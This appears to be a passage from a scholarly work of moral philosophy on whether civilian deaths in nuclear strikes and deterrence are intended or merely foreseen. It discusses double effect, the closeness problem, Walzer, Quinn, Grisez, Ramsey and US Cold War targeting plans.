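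## Whether civilians killed in a strike on a military target are killed intentionally

Most people agree that someone who aims a nuclear warhead at the population of a city kills its people intentionally. They disagree about a warhead aimed at a military target with civilians nearby. Wicker discusses a strike on the Soviet naval headquarters near Murmansk, which, according to a BBC broadcast, seems to have been one of the targets Cold War strategists had in mind. The headquarters is a legitimate target in wartime, but women, children and old people live on the base, and a submarine commander who fires at it knows he will kill them. Suppose he wants only to disable the headquarters and would be glad to learn that the families had moved away. On Ramsey's view he does not intend their deaths, but Wicker thinks he does.

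### The absence test

One test of whether an army intends to kill civilians is whether its plan would succeed just as well if they were absent. McMahan describes this absence test in connection with tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields. Its supporters say that if the plan would succeed just as well, the army does not intend to kill the civilians. For example, a warhead would destroy a headquarters just as thoroughly if the families nearby were away, so the test classes their deaths as unintended.

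The answer would change if the commander, like the terror bomber, was counting on the deaths to frighten the enemy government into making peace. It would also change if he could have hit an equally useful headquarters on an empty stretch of coast but chose this one because of the families.

The test needs a miracle because in practice the commander cannot destroy the headquarters without killing the families. If he heard that they were unharmed, he would conclude that the missile had missed, so news of their deaths would in a sense be good news. Bennett, who examined a very similar test, saw that it works only if we imagine that the deaths and their effects do not occur but leave the causes of the deaths unchanged. The explosion and the destruction of the headquarters are not effects of the deaths, so we still imagine them happening.

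McMahan says that no test for telling intended results from foreseen ones is generally accepted. He quotes a 1982 study, *The Church and the Bomb*, which holds that the civilian deaths around a nuclear battlefield are not incidental but "what one is aiming to do" in choosing such a weapon. The choice of weapon can be evidence of an aim. If the commander's navy could apparently have destroyed the headquarters with ordinary bombs, it should have to explain why it used a nuclear one. But it might have done so because ordinary bombs would not reach a deep bunker, which involves no wish to kill civilians. The study is right that these deaths would not be accidental, but deaths that are not accidental can still be unintended.

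### The closeness problem

The absence test gives a plausible answer about Murmansk, but very similar reasoning gives absurd answers elsewhere. The British philosopher Philippa Foot gives an example in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind him. Suppose the others blast him out with a stick of dynamite and say that they merely foresaw his death, because they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot finds this excuse ridiculous and thinks that defenders of double effect would too, since his death is far too close to what the explorers are trying to do. But she expects these defenders to have considerable trouble saying how close is too close, a difficulty known as the closeness problem.

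The absence test makes the explorers' excuse look better than it is, because they have no use for the fat man and would walk out if he vanished. Used alone, the test excuses anyone who kills a person for being in the way. The families at Murmansk are not in anyone's way, so this flaw does not by itself undermine the answer about them.

Foot was replying to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had raised the same difficulty about craniotomy, an operation in which a surgeon crushes the skull of a child during labour because the mother will otherwise die. Catholic moralists who relied on double effect condemned craniotomy as intentional killing, although they allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's womb, which also kills the child. Hart objected that the child's death is not strictly a means of saving the mother. The surgeon needs the skull to be smaller, and if the child somehow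 survived, the operation would have worked just as well. Foot accepts that the doctrine's wording allows this reading but thinks the reading would make nonsense of the doctrine.

Bennett extended the problem to the terror bomber. As McMahan explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), the bomber only needs the enemy government to believe the civilians are dead until it surrenders. His plan would still succeed if they had secretly survived in deep shelters, so he can claim to intend only that they seem dead. He fails the absence test, because bombing an empty city would not have the same effect, but he passes a narrower test on which he intends his victims' deaths only if he needs them to die. Hardly anyone who kills for a purpose strictly needs the death itself, so on this narrow account of intention double effect would forbid almost nothing.

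Defenders of the commander at Murmansk need an account of intention under which the terror bomber kills civilians intentionally. Under such an account, the commander's killing of civilians might also count as intentional.

### Quinn and other repairs

The obvious repair is to count anything very close to what someone aims at as part of his aim. Whether the commander in the Murmansk case then intends the families' deaths depends on how we measure closeness. If a death is close whenever it is certain to follow, he intends them. But then a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the bombs will kill a civilian caretaker next door, intends that death too, and the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths disappears. If a death is close only when it is practically the same thing as what the agent means to do to the victim, as when someone means to blow a man to pieces, the commander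 does not intend the families' deaths, because he does not mean to do anything to them. An order to flatten everything within two miles of the headquarters would be a harder case, because the families' homes would be part of the target and destroying inhabited homes is very close to killing the people in them.

Another repair is to point out that the terror bomber needs some way of making people seem dead and has chosen to kill them, so killing them is his means after all. Here too, the commander does not kill the families intentionally, since killing them is not how he destroys the headquarters.

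McMahan thinks both repairs rule out too much. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flamethrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say the defender may intend to disable the attacker and merely foresee the death, and McMahan finds this plausible. But if the terror bomber kills people as a means of making them seem dead, the defender apparently kills the attacker as a means of disabling him.

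Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, tried to do without the idea of closeness. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn 1989), he lets the terror bomber say that he does not strictly intend any deaths, and objects to something else. Quinn distinguishes two ways of harming people:

- **Direct harm.** The agent deliberately involves people in something because involving them serves his purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result.
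- **Indirect harm.** The agent intends nothing of that kind for the people he harms, or what he does intend for them does not contribute to the harm.

Direct harm is harder to justify. The terror bomber may not need anyone to die, but he does need his bombs to hit people. The explorers need to blast the fat man, and the surgeon needs to crush the skull. Quinn's roughly Kantian objection is that such acts, in addition to the harm, involve an offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes".

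The commander at Murmansk harms the families only indirectly, because he has no purpose that involves them. A mother on the base could complain that he gives her children's lives too little weight, but not that he is using them. But an absolutist could not adopt Quinn's version as it stands. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Quinn thinks a large enough benefit can justify direct harm, so his version does not always forbid terror bombing.

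Critics also found that Quinn's definition of direct harm covers people it should not. McMahan imagines a man who asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. The nephew did something seriously wrong if he was hoping for the one-in-a-million chance of an inheritance, but not if he was thinking only of his car. Quinn's definition seems to count the request as direct harm in both cases. Quinn limits his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights anyway, but this request violates no right, so the principle excuses the greedy nephew as well. McMahan still considers Quinn's proposal the most promising one available and offers his own paper as a friendly revision.

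Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn's definition still faces the closeness problem. In their example, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date there, and he lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan, violated his right not to be deceived, and so contributed to his death, but he plainly did nothing like terror bombing. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the very thing that served Jack's purpose, which was Sam's absence from the library, not his drive to the coffeehouse. But the terror bomber can then say that only the appearance of death served his purpose, and that he could in principle have created it with Hollywood special effects.

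According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged. The problem makes it seriously hard to say exactly why the terror bomber's act is worse. But in all the cases that raise it, people do something to their victims, or get them to do something, for a purpose. The commander does nothing of the kind to the families, so the lack of a solution does not show that he intends their deaths.

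### Flies, bees and a net

Wicker argues from an example that Quinlan suggested to him. A man drives down a motorway and unavoidably kills some flies on his windscreen. Their deaths are a side effect and not part of his action. Quinlan died in February 2009, before he could respond to Wicker's argument.

Wicker replies that whether a death is a side effect depends on the right description of what the driver is doing. If he is visiting his aunt, the flies' deaths are a side effect. If he has agreed to collect flies for an entomologist friend, killing them is part of what he is doing, although he works the pedals in the same way. He may be doing both on the same journey.

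Wicker then supposes that the law allows people to kill flies but not bees, and that anyone who drives down this motorway will certainly kill some of each. If the police stop the driver and find dead bees on his windscreen, he cannot excuse himself by saying that he meant to kill only the flies. That would treat his intention like a searchlight that he can point at the flies and away from the bees, which is Anscombe's complaint about "directing" an intention. Killing the bees is "part and parcel" of doing what Fred asked. Fred cannot help by rewording his request either. If he asks the driver to kill only flies, he is asking for the impossible. If Fred, knowing about the bees, just asks him to drive down the motorway, he has authorised their deaths and both men are answerable.

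In the Murmansk case, the flies stand for the headquarters staff, the bees for the families, and Fred's request for the order to fire. Nobody could carry out an order to kill only the combatants, and an order to fire even though the families will certainly die is an order to commit a crime. Wicker cannot think of a third way to word the order.

Someone suggested to Wicker that the driver might fit a net that let flies through and kept bees out. He agrees that this would change the description of the act. If a few bees still got through, their deaths would be real side effects, and a court could ask whether there were too many of them. But he knows of no equivalent for a strike on Murmansk. He does not think accurate missiles and careful targeting are enough, because planning to avoid murder is not the same as preventing it. He wants a method that would ensure most of the innocent people on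 the base survived.

Wicker is right that the driver is guilty, and that the commander cannot reduce his action to pressing a button. But he has not shown that the driver intends to kill bees. He defines a side effect as one for which the agent is not answerable, so if the driver is answerable for the bees' deaths, they cannot be side effects. Defenders of double effect do not use the term this way. Gould points out that even the strictest of them hold people responsible for harm that they foresee but do not intend, and that an injury may call for reparation even when it was permissible. Foot gives the example of merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew was poisonous. The deaths were not part of their plan, yet she counts them as murderers, just as she would gravediggers who gave away the same oil to create business for themselves.

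The law about bees also differs from the absolutist's rule against killing the innocent, because it forbids killing bees knowingly, while the absolutist's rule forbids only intentional killing. The driver therefore breaks the law whatever he intends. The absence test easily separates the flies from the bees, since Fred needs the flies as specimens but would still have everything he wanted if there were no bees.

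Wicker faces a further difficulty because the net does not work perfectly. A driver who fits it may still be sure of killing some bees, yet Wicker calls their deaths side effects, so he cannot hold that every death someone foresees with certainty is intended. The driver with the net tries to spare the bees and kills fewer of them. These are good reasons to judge him less harshly, but they concern care and proportion rather than intention, since an attacker who expects to kill ten civilians may have the same aim as one who expects to kill ten thousand.

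Wicker could instead use "intend" in a wider sense. Gould says that lawyers in English-speaking countries generally follow the Utilitarians, who counted every consequence that a person foresees as intended. In that sense the commander intends to kill the families, but so does almost everyone who orders an air raid, and double effect can no longer distinguish between them. Gould also discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman, who takes a position in between. Bratman thinks that a marathon runner who knows the race will wear down his shoes wears them down intentionally but does not intend to, since he makes no effort to wear them down. Likewise, the commander may kill the families intentionally without intending to. This fits ordinary speech quite well and may be what Wicker has in mind, but it does not show that the strike fails double effect, which depends on the commander's ends and means.

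### Knobe's finding

Wicker trusts juries to choose the right description, as they do when they decide whether someone dropped poison into a teacup by accident. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe are a reason for caution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they disapprove of it. Gilbert Harman had noticed this pattern in 1976.

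The encyclopedia illustrates this with a runaway trolley. If someone steers the trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman, many readers will feel he intended to kill the workman. If he had steered it away from five people and into the same workman, they might say he merely foresaw the death. Yet the death plays the same part in both plans, since it does nothing to save either the flower or the five people.

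Jurors might therefore call the families' deaths intentional because they find nuclear weapons monstrous, or collateral because they approve of the strike. People's sense of whether a death was intentional is weak evidence when they already have strong moral views about the case. This is a problem for any defender of double effect who first decides which attacks are permissible and then describes the attacker's intention to match. But Knobe's finding does not show that there is no fact about what the attacker intended. Someone who loathes the commander's plan can still judge correctly whether he needs the families' deaths in order to destroy the headquarters.

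### Craniotomy and the natural-law case

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle agreed with Wicker that the nuclear deterrent was murderous, but their account of intention does not support his argument about the strike. Boyle, quoted by Gould, says that people intend their goals and the precise states of affairs they are committed to bringing about for the sake of those goals. On this account, everything else is a side effect, even if it is certain. In later work, they applied the account to craniotomy. They argued that a surgeon who crushes a child's skull to save the mother needs to make the skull smaller but need not intend the child's death, a conclusion that Foot thought would make nonsense of double effect.

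If they are right, the commander at Murmansk has an even better defence than the surgeon, who deliberately does something to the child's body that is bound to kill the child. The commander does nothing deliberately to the families, so it is hard to see how Finnis, Grisez and Boyle could call his strike an intentional killing. They could still call it unfair if his government would never accept such a strike on its own people as a reasonable part of war. But that would be a judgment about proportionality, and their argument against the deterrent was that it broke an absolute rule.

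The three authors can object to deterrence without condemning every nuclear strike, but against a state that really did aim only at places like the headquarters near Murmansk, their case has to rest on the threat. They would have to show that the state counts on the prospect of the families' deaths to frighten its enemy, even if it would not intend those deaths when it fired.

Their narrow account also gives the terror bomber an excuse, since he can say that he intends only to make people seem dead. They can reply that he does this by blowing people up, and that blowing people up is killing them. But the surgeon crushes the child's skull, and someone could equally say that crushing a child's skull is killing it. They need to explain why the death is part of the bomber's means but not part of the surgeon's.

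### Walzer's requirement of due care

The commander may be wrong to cause the families' deaths even if he does not intend them. Walzer amends double effect to require that a soldier also intend to reduce the harm he foresees. Frank Richards did this when he shouted a warning into cellars before throwing bombs into them, at some risk to himself.

Walzer draws the amendment partly from a British journalist's account of the Korean War. When American troops came under fire from a hillside, they stopped and called in tanks, aircraft and artillery, which also killed any civilians nearby. Their officers did not intend those deaths and were trying to protect their own men. Walzer says they should have sent out a patrol first and accepted the danger to it. Free French pilots did accept greater danger when they bombed factories in occupied France, flying very low to make their bombing more precise.

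In 1943 the British wanted to destroy a plant at Vemork in Norway that made heavy water for the German atomic research programme. They sent commandos, partly because an air raid was more likely to injure civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died, but the second succeeded without casualties. The Germans then repaired the plant and tightened its security, and American planes bombed it, killing 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer thinks double effect justified an air raid only after the repairs and the tighter security. In his view, soldiers must accept more risk roughly until any further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

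A commander who fires a missile from a distant submarine takes almost no risk to protect the families at Murmansk. On Walzer's view, his government should first have asked whether it could disable the headquarters with a smaller warhead, conventional bombs or a ground raid, even if some of its own servicemen would die as a result. The rules of customary international law quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia also require an attacker to take all feasible precautions and to give an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit one. The commander would probably invoke that exception, because a warning early enough for the families to leave would also let the admirals escape.

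The same rules require the defending side to do what it can to move civilians away from military targets. Walzer thinks that whoever puts civilians in danger shares responsibility for what happens to them, as the Germans did when they forced French workers into war production. The Soviet navy would be partly to blame if children it housed beside its headquarters were killed, but the attacker would still have a duty to the children.

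With his amendment, Walzer gets most of what Wicker wanted from the net without claiming that the commander intends the deaths. Wicker would forbid an attack in which no precaution would save most of the civilians, but Walzer would allow it if the attackers had accepted all the risk he requires and the deaths were still proportionate to the value of the target. A nuclear warhead would probably kill far more people at Murmansk than the bombers did at Vemork, so the commander's defence would depend heavily on proportionality.

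### Thomson and Scanlon on permissibility

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon think that the commander's intentions do not determine whether he may fire. McMahan discusses Thomson's example of Alfred, who buys what he believes is poison in order to kill his dying wife. The substance is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obvious that Alfred may give it to her, even though he will be trying to murder her. McMahan replies that Alfred may give it to her, but not with the intention of killing her. He admits that other people might have good reason to encourage Alfred anyway, which makes it rather awkward to insist that Alfred would be acting impermissibly.

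Scanlon allows that an intention can reveal a fault in how someone decided what to do. Suppose two commanders could carry out the same strike on Murmansk, and one would fire because he wanted to kill the families there. Scanlon could condemn that commander's reasoning, but he would judge the strike itself by its effects. This view has some appeal, since the strike would harm the families equally whichever commander fired.

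Scanlon then needs another explanation of why terror bombing is wrong. He says that deadly force in war is permissible only under three conditions:

1. The attacker can expect some military advantage from it, such as destroying enemy troops or weapons.
2. The expected harm to civilians is as small as it can be while still gaining that advantage.
3. The harm is proportionate to the importance of the advantage.

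A strike on a town of no military value fails the first condition, even if it would frighten the enemy into surrendering the next day. McMahan objects that military advantage matters only because it helps to achieve a just cause, which the terror bomber may achieve just as quickly. Scanlon still has to explain why it matters whether victory comes from destroying a headquarters or from frightening people. Thomson has a similar difficulty. McMahan reports that Thomson once thought terror bombing wrong mainly because it is hardly ever necessary, which implies that it would be permissible if it worked better than attacking military targets.

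Defenders of double effect and their critics disagree less about Murmansk than this dispute suggests. Someone who accepts the absence test classes the families' deaths as unintended, but must still ask whether they are proportionate and whether the attacker could have avoided them. Scanlon asks the same questions without first asking about intention. The two sides do disagree about a commander who fires at the headquarters because he wants the families dead. A state that aims only at headquarters, but relies on the enemy's fear for the families who live there, may have something in common with him.

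## Whether a deterrent that works through fear of civilian deaths intends those deaths

Even if a submarine commander who fires at a headquarters near Murmansk does not intend to kill the families there, his government may have chosen its strategy because the danger to them deters the enemy. Ramsey relied on the prospect of collateral deaths more than on any of his other sources of deterrence. A state that took his advice would never target civilians, but it would be safe largely because its enemy knew how many of them would die. Walzer and Grisez both thought that such a state could not call these deaths a side effect, although they argued for this differently.

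### Walzer and Grisez on side effects that a strategy needs

Walzer accepts that Ramsey's state would not be planning the civilian deaths, but he points out that its attitude to them would be odd. The state would avoid these deaths if it could, "though it is clearly a good thing that we cannot". A commander in an ordinary war has no reason to be glad that his bombs will kill civilians near the target.

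Walzer then argues that if counterforce war killed no civilians, or only a few in ways that an attacker could control, it "could play no part in Ramsey's strategy". Ramsey calls the deaths incidental but gives them the central part in his plan, so for Walzer "the word 'collateral' seems to have lost much of its meaning". Walzer concludes that anyone who designs such a strategy must accept moral responsibility for the effects "on which he is so radically dependent".

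Walzer doesn't say that Ramsey's state intends the deaths as a terror bomber does. He allows that killing people without aiming at them may have "some moral significance", but not enough to support a whole theory of justified deterrence. He places Ramsey's appeals to collateral deaths, ambiguity and bluff on a scale of increasing moral danger that ends with a real commitment to destroying cities. He doubts that "the differences make a difference", and thinks that a moralist who forbids only that commitment will make people cynical about his reasons. He borrows Anscombe's phrase "double-think about double effect" for stretching the doctrine to cover nuclear deterrence, and worries that soldiers may then stop taking it seriously in conventional war, where it can still restrain them.

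Ramsey could accept the charge of responsibility, because defenders of double effect already hold people responsible for harm they foresee but do not intend. He denied only that his state intends to kill civilians, and Walzer's point about dependence does not prove that it has this intention.

Grisez (1982), in *If the Present United States Nuclear Deterrent Is Evil*, argues that a deterrent that works through fear of civilian deaths does intend those deaths. He considers the objection that the United States might aim all its weapons at military objectives. He answers that the policy's purpose would still be deterrence, and that the deaths of millions of innocent people would still be "an essential part of the threatened harm". His general rule is that destruction that is only a side effect of a person's outward behaviour still belongs to what that person morally does if it is "essential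 to the attainment of one's purpose". He concludes that "targeting is not the issue". Under this rule, two crews could fire the same missile at the same base and only one be committing murder, because only its government's purpose required civilian deaths.

Johnson complains that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez stretch the idea of intention further than Ramsey would have accepted. He thinks they count what an attacker knows about his target, such as the size of Moscow's population, as part of what he intends. This objection would be decisive if Grisez were arguing from knowledge, since he would then have to condemn almost every air raid near a town. But in his 1982 article Grisez argues from the government's purpose, not its knowledge. He says that the government chooses the deaths because its threat requires them.

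Grisez's argument has a different weakness. A deterrent that works kills nobody, so its purpose cannot depend on the deaths. The government needs its enemy to expect them. Grisez therefore has to show that nobody can rely on this expectation without also willing the deaths.

### Relying on a fear

Ramsey's best reply is that people often rely on someone's fear of a result without intending it. A mother tempted to commit fraud might hold back because prison would be hard on her children. Legislators know that this thought keeps many parents honest, and they may be glad of it. But a judge who sends a guilty mother to prison does not intend her children to suffer. The state has another reason to imprison her, and the judge should be delighted if an aunt takes the children in. It would be different if the judge added a year to her sentence because her children would miss her, or if the legislature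 forbade aunts to help.

Quinlan states this reply most clearly. He calls noncombatant deaths "truly unpurposed" if the attacker chooses targets to get his results without them and minimizes their number. The prospect of these deaths may still help to deter an aggressor, but he holds that this "does not morally invalidate the concept". He says something similar about cities. An aggressor, especially a totalitarian one that judges others by its own standards, might never feel sure that the defender would keep to its declared policy under the stress of war. Quinlan calls the extra fear a "deterrent bonus" and thinks it innocent as long as the government means what it declares and plans accordingly.

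Quinlan relies on civilian deaths less than Ramsey does. He hoped that the threat of damage to legitimate targets would be enough to deter. He had in mind attacks that would disrupt an aggressor's economy, weaken its political control at home, or destroy the forces it needed for conquest. He did not mean destroying the enemy's missiles before launch, which he thought infeasible. The damage only had to outweigh what the aggressor hoped to gain. If the threat of such damage would deter by itself, the deterrent would not depend on the aggressor's fear of civilian deaths.

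Quinlan may not be able to keep the two kinds of damage separate. He imagines a society left "too preoccupied with reconstruction and social cohesion" to continue a war abroad, and much of that preoccupation would presumably come from deaths and injuries. A planner who counted on grief and panic to weaken a regime would need civilian casualties in much the same way as the terror bomber does, but one who counted only on wrecked railways and power stations would not.

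Ramsey can also appeal to Grisez, who allows people to prevent a wrong by threatening what they would be permitted to do. So if the strike on Murmansk would be permissible, a government should be able to threaten it and to describe truthfully what it would do, just as a father who threatens a kidnapper may mention that the kidnapper has a family to support. To reject this argument, Grisez would have to say that a government that deters in this way is threatening more than the strike.

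### Fear, risk and death

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three things that a deterrer might intend:

1. The fear: enemy leaders are afraid of what a war would do to their people.
2. The risk: those people are in real danger, so that the leaders have something to be afraid of.
3. The deaths: the people will die if the deterrer carries out his plan.

Every deterrer intends the fear. Nobody in this debate thinks it wrong in itself to frighten a government out of starting a war.

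The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, lists some ways a government can cause this fear without a conditional intention to retaliate. It might pretend to have the intention, make retaliation automatic, let the enemy fear its uncontrolled rage, or leave it uncertain what would happen. Only the pretence could leave the enemy's civilians perfectly safe, and only if nobody down the chain of command was ready to fire. Automatic retaliation would put them in as much danger as a firm intention, and Walzer held that the people who set it up would intend the result. A government that relied on rage or uncertainty would also put civilians at risk, though perhaps without having decided to kill anyone.

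*Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) describes a similar difference between deterrence by deliberate threat and deterrence that comes from an "existential situation of chance". When two hostile countries have nuclear weapons, each one's civilians are in some danger whatever either government intends, because a crisis might get out of control. A government may benefit from this danger without having arranged it. It intends the danger only if it creates or maintains it in order to cause fear.

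Someone can intend a risk without intending the harm. A tightrope walker who refuses a net because the crowd pays to see danger intends the danger but not a fall. Unlike the families at Murmansk, however, she chose to be in danger. A government that kept those families in danger to frighten their rulers would be treating them as available for its purposes, which is what Quinn found offensive in terror bombing. That seems a serious wrong even if the government never intends to kill them, but a rule against intentional killing does not clearly forbid it.

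Ramsey's defense of deterrence requires that the state intend only the fear of civilian deaths. The state may know and say that the risk of those deaths is real, but it may not keep the risk real in order to cause fear. Walzer's argument requires only that the state intend the risk. He holds a government responsible for a danger it has created to keep itself safe, whatever its crews would intend if they fired. Grisez's argument against deterrence requires an intention to kill, because its first premise is that choosing to kill the innocent is always wrong.

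When a government threatens a city, intending the risk to civilians is close to intending their deaths. A bank robber who threatens a hostage has no reason to plan to shoot him except to make the threat real, and a government has no other reason to plan a city's destruction. Both have planned to kill people, whereas a plan to destroy a missile base can have a military reason of its own. The deaths themselves cannot deter a war, because they would occur only after it had begun. The government intends them only if it has planned something it would not have planned for military reasons alone.

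### Two states with the same target list

The absence test can help show whether a government has done this. First Things' *Collateral Damage* discusses an imagined air raid on police stations and logistical centres in London, and classes the civilian deaths as a side effect because the raiders would have achieved their strategic aim without them. A deterrent's strategic aim is to prevent an attack, so the test must be applied in peacetime. It then depends on how the deterring state would respond if the government it threatens moved its civilians away from its bases, which that government could actually do.

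Two hypothetical states, Arvia and Belmark, face the same enemy. Each aims a hundred missiles, with warheads of the same size, at the same hundred airfields, naval headquarters and missile bases. Each says it does not target civilians but expects its strikes to kill about two million of them. The enemy then builds new towns fifty miles from the nearest base and moves every family there, which reduces expected civilian deaths almost to zero.

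Arvia's generals report that the enemy now has less to fear. The government is uneasy about this but pleased about the families, and it does not change its targets. To make up for the lost fear, it strengthens its conventional forces and buys more missiles to use against armoured divisions in open country.

Belmark's government treats the resettlement as a hostile act. It finds a small radio mast in one of the new towns and adds it to the target list as a military communications site. When it has no more masts to list, it orders warheads large enough that an explosion at a base will destroy the towns fifty miles away.

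Belmark still aims only at military targets, but its new plans would break Ramsey's rules. The larger warheads would add nothing to an attack on the bases, so the only reason to order them is to reach the people in the towns. If Belmark fired them, it would be killing those people intentionally. Belmark wanted civilians to be at risk because the risk created fear, and it has planned to kill them in order to restore that risk. Arvia wanted the fear too, but was willing to do without the part that came from the prospect of civilian deaths. Dworkin's two imaginary devices differed in the same way, since only the owner of the autoretaliator would have to change his plans if the enemy's civilians moved away.

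The resettlement shows what each state would do, but does not by itself prove what it intended beforehand. A man who would steal if he were starving is not a thief while he has enough to eat. Similarly, Belmark may have drawn up its original list for good military reasons and turned to murder only when the threat no longer caused enough fear. Whether the original plan was already murderous depends on why each target was chosen. If Belmark passed over useful bases in empty country and picked less useful ones beside large towns, the civilians were part of its plan from the beginning. Kenny could condemn Belmark in either case, because he objects to a government's willingness to massacre people, even without a settled intention to do so.

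A harder case is a poorer Arvia that cannot afford more missiles or tanks. Without the families, the hundred bases are not enough to deter anyone, yet Arvia refuses to aim at the new towns even when the enemy begins to mass its army on the border. This state depended on the civilian deaths as heavily as Walzer says Ramsey did, but it seems never to have intended them, just as a firm can depend on its rival's bad luck without intending it. So Walzer's argument from dependence does not show that Ramsey's state intends to kill civilians.

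It does show why such a state would be hard to trust. Few governments would behave like the poorer Arvia with an army massing on their border, and a government that relies on collateral deaths always has a reason to keep the enemy's civilians within range. Kenny asks whether a threat of anything less than a murderous attack could deter at all. If not, every government determined to keep its deterrent would have to behave like Belmark once its enemy's civilians had moved.

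### Ramsey's two calculations and Miller's criticism

In a passage from *The Just War* that Pavlischek (2010) quotes, Ramsey says that nobody may "calculate a prudent number of babies to be murdered" for the sake of good consequences, such as putting pressure on a government. But he says a commander may and must calculate how many civilians will die as an unavoidable side effect of an attack on the enemy's forces.

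A commander weighing a strike asks how many deaths the target could justify at most, and every death counts against the strike. A strategist who relies on collateral deaths to deter has to ask how many deaths it would take to frighten the enemy enough, and each death up to that number counts in the plan's favour. He could try to keep the two questions apart by letting the generals choose targets for military reasons and merely noting how frightening the result was. But if the result was not frightening enough, he would have to accept a weaker deterrent or ask the generals for more deaths. Asking for more would be very close to calculating how many deaths deterrence requires, which Ramsey forbids.

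The American religious ethicist Richard B. Miller thought that Ramsey's argument failed on both intention and proportionality. In *Love, Intention and Proportion* (1988), he traces its weaknesses to two themes in Ramsey's ethics. The main one is protection, the duty of love from which Ramsey derived his ban on attacking the innocent. The less obvious one is preservation, which Miller argues keeps Ramsey from following protection to its full implications.

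This diagnosis fits the appeal to collateral deaths well. Someone who wanted to protect the enemy's children would hope that their families moved away from the bases, while someone who wanted above all to preserve the peace would have a reason to hope that they stayed. Ramsey needed both attitudes, because he refused to aim at cities out of love for the enemy's children and expected the danger to those children to keep the peace. He never wanted anyone to plan like Belmark, but his theory does little to help a government resist the temptation.

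### Evidence about a real state

Official denials and target lists are not enough to settle what a real government intends. Arvia and Belmark had the same target list, and before the resettlement both could have said, as President Reagan's national security adviser did, that they did not target the population "as such".

Records of how planners chose targets and weapons would be better evidence of whether they intended civilian deaths. Quinlan counts such deaths as unpurposed only if planners try to avoid them. Planners who met this condition would have used the smallest warhead that would destroy each base, left out minor bases with many civilians nearby, and welcomed more accurate missiles, which do the same military damage with smaller explosions. Quinlan thought in 1984 that greater accuracy and lower yields were making more discriminate plans possible, but he admitted that much of the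 earlier planning had clearly been done without his criteria in mind.

Each strike must also have a real military purpose. Destroying a missile silo is pointless if the missile has already been launched. A government that planned to attack silos it expected to be empty, knowing that the fallout would reach a city, would need some other explanation for the plan.

How officials used estimates of the expected deaths would also matter. If they judged a plan too weak because it killed too few people, they would be treating the deaths as a means, whereas planners who regarded the deaths as a harm would record them in order to reduce them.

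The size of an arsenal may also be evidence of what a state intends. A state following Ramsey's model would count the military targets it might justly attack and buy enough missiles to destroy them, with some in reserve. Robert McNamara instead said, in a passage Grisez quotes, that after absorbing a surprise attack the United States must still be able to damage the aggressor until its society was "simply no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". In their 1982 statement, the Joint Chiefs called for damage "disproportionate to any goals that rational Soviet leaders might hope to achieve". Neither standard refers to what the United States would need to destroy to stop an invasion.

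Finally, one could look at how a government reacts when its enemy protects its own people. According to Political Theology, Cold War strategists debated whether each superpower had to leave its cities vulnerable, since effective defences might weaken deterrence and tempt the other side to strike first in a crisis. A government that wanted only to threaten military bases would not object in principle to its enemy's bomb shelters. But a sudden evacuation during a crisis could mean that the enemy was about to attack, which would alarm even Arvia. An objection to slow, permanent resettlement when there is no crisis would be much stronger evidence.

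The evidence about the United States during the Cold War is mixed. Political Theology reports that American war plans moved towards counterforce targets from the Kennedy administration onward, while the declared policy of assured destruction still rested on the danger to Soviet cities and their people. The American target list was becoming like Arvia's, but the country's leaders said openly that it was safe because it could destroy Soviet society. Some of what they said may have been for show. If they meant it, Grisez was right about the deterrent of his own day, even though his general rule about side effects would also condemn states more like Arvia.

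## Whether nuclear strikes could be proportionate: war plans, weapons and casualty estimates

Even if an attacker does not intend to kill civilians, his strike is wrong if it kills too many for the good it does. Ramsey expected some nuclear strikes to pass this test and left it to statesmen to judge which. O'Brien could imagine a few, such as an attack on tanks in open country. Whether the strikes in a real war plan would pass depends on the targets, the size and accuracy of the weapons, and the enemy's response. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, which has declassified some of its older plans.

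### What American planners aimed at

In 1963 Robert McNamara told the president that the United States would aim 533 warheads at urban industry and centres of government in the Soviet bloc. Dill and Sagan (2025), in *Creeds and Contestation*, report that these attacks were supposed to destroy 150 cities and 30 per cent of the population. The standard that Grisez quoted, a quarter of the Soviet population, was slightly lower. Planners who work to such a figure count the deaths as a success, so they cannot ask whether the deaths are proportionate.

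In the 1970s the Nixon administration said that it did not target civilian populations "per se". A Pentagon memorandum of 1975 noted that officials could use this change to "reduce the moral onus associated with US nuclear doctrine". But a 1974 directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), told planners to threaten the enemy's ability to recover after a nuclear war. They had to aim at one or more industrial sites in each of the 250 largest Soviet and 125 largest Chinese urban areas. Half of China's industry was in 25 cities, so the rule sent warheads to many places with little industry. Officials dropped it for China when they realised it would kill more civilians and destroy less war industry.

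Lewis and Sagan (2016), in *The Nuclear Necessity Principle*, add that the Soviet targets reportedly included fertilizer factories, whose loss would have starved the survivors. It is hard to see what could make such deaths proportionate. Hurka counts only the goods contained in a war's just cause, and a country defending itself against an invasion does not need the enemy's people to go hungry for years afterwards.

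In the 1980s civilian officials asked for an option that would spare targets in Soviet cities at first, so that Soviet leaders would have a reason to stop fighting. Air force planners defined an urban area as the part of a city where 95 per cent of the people lived. City centres full of government offices have few residents, so most of them could still be attacked. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, discovered this only late in the decade.

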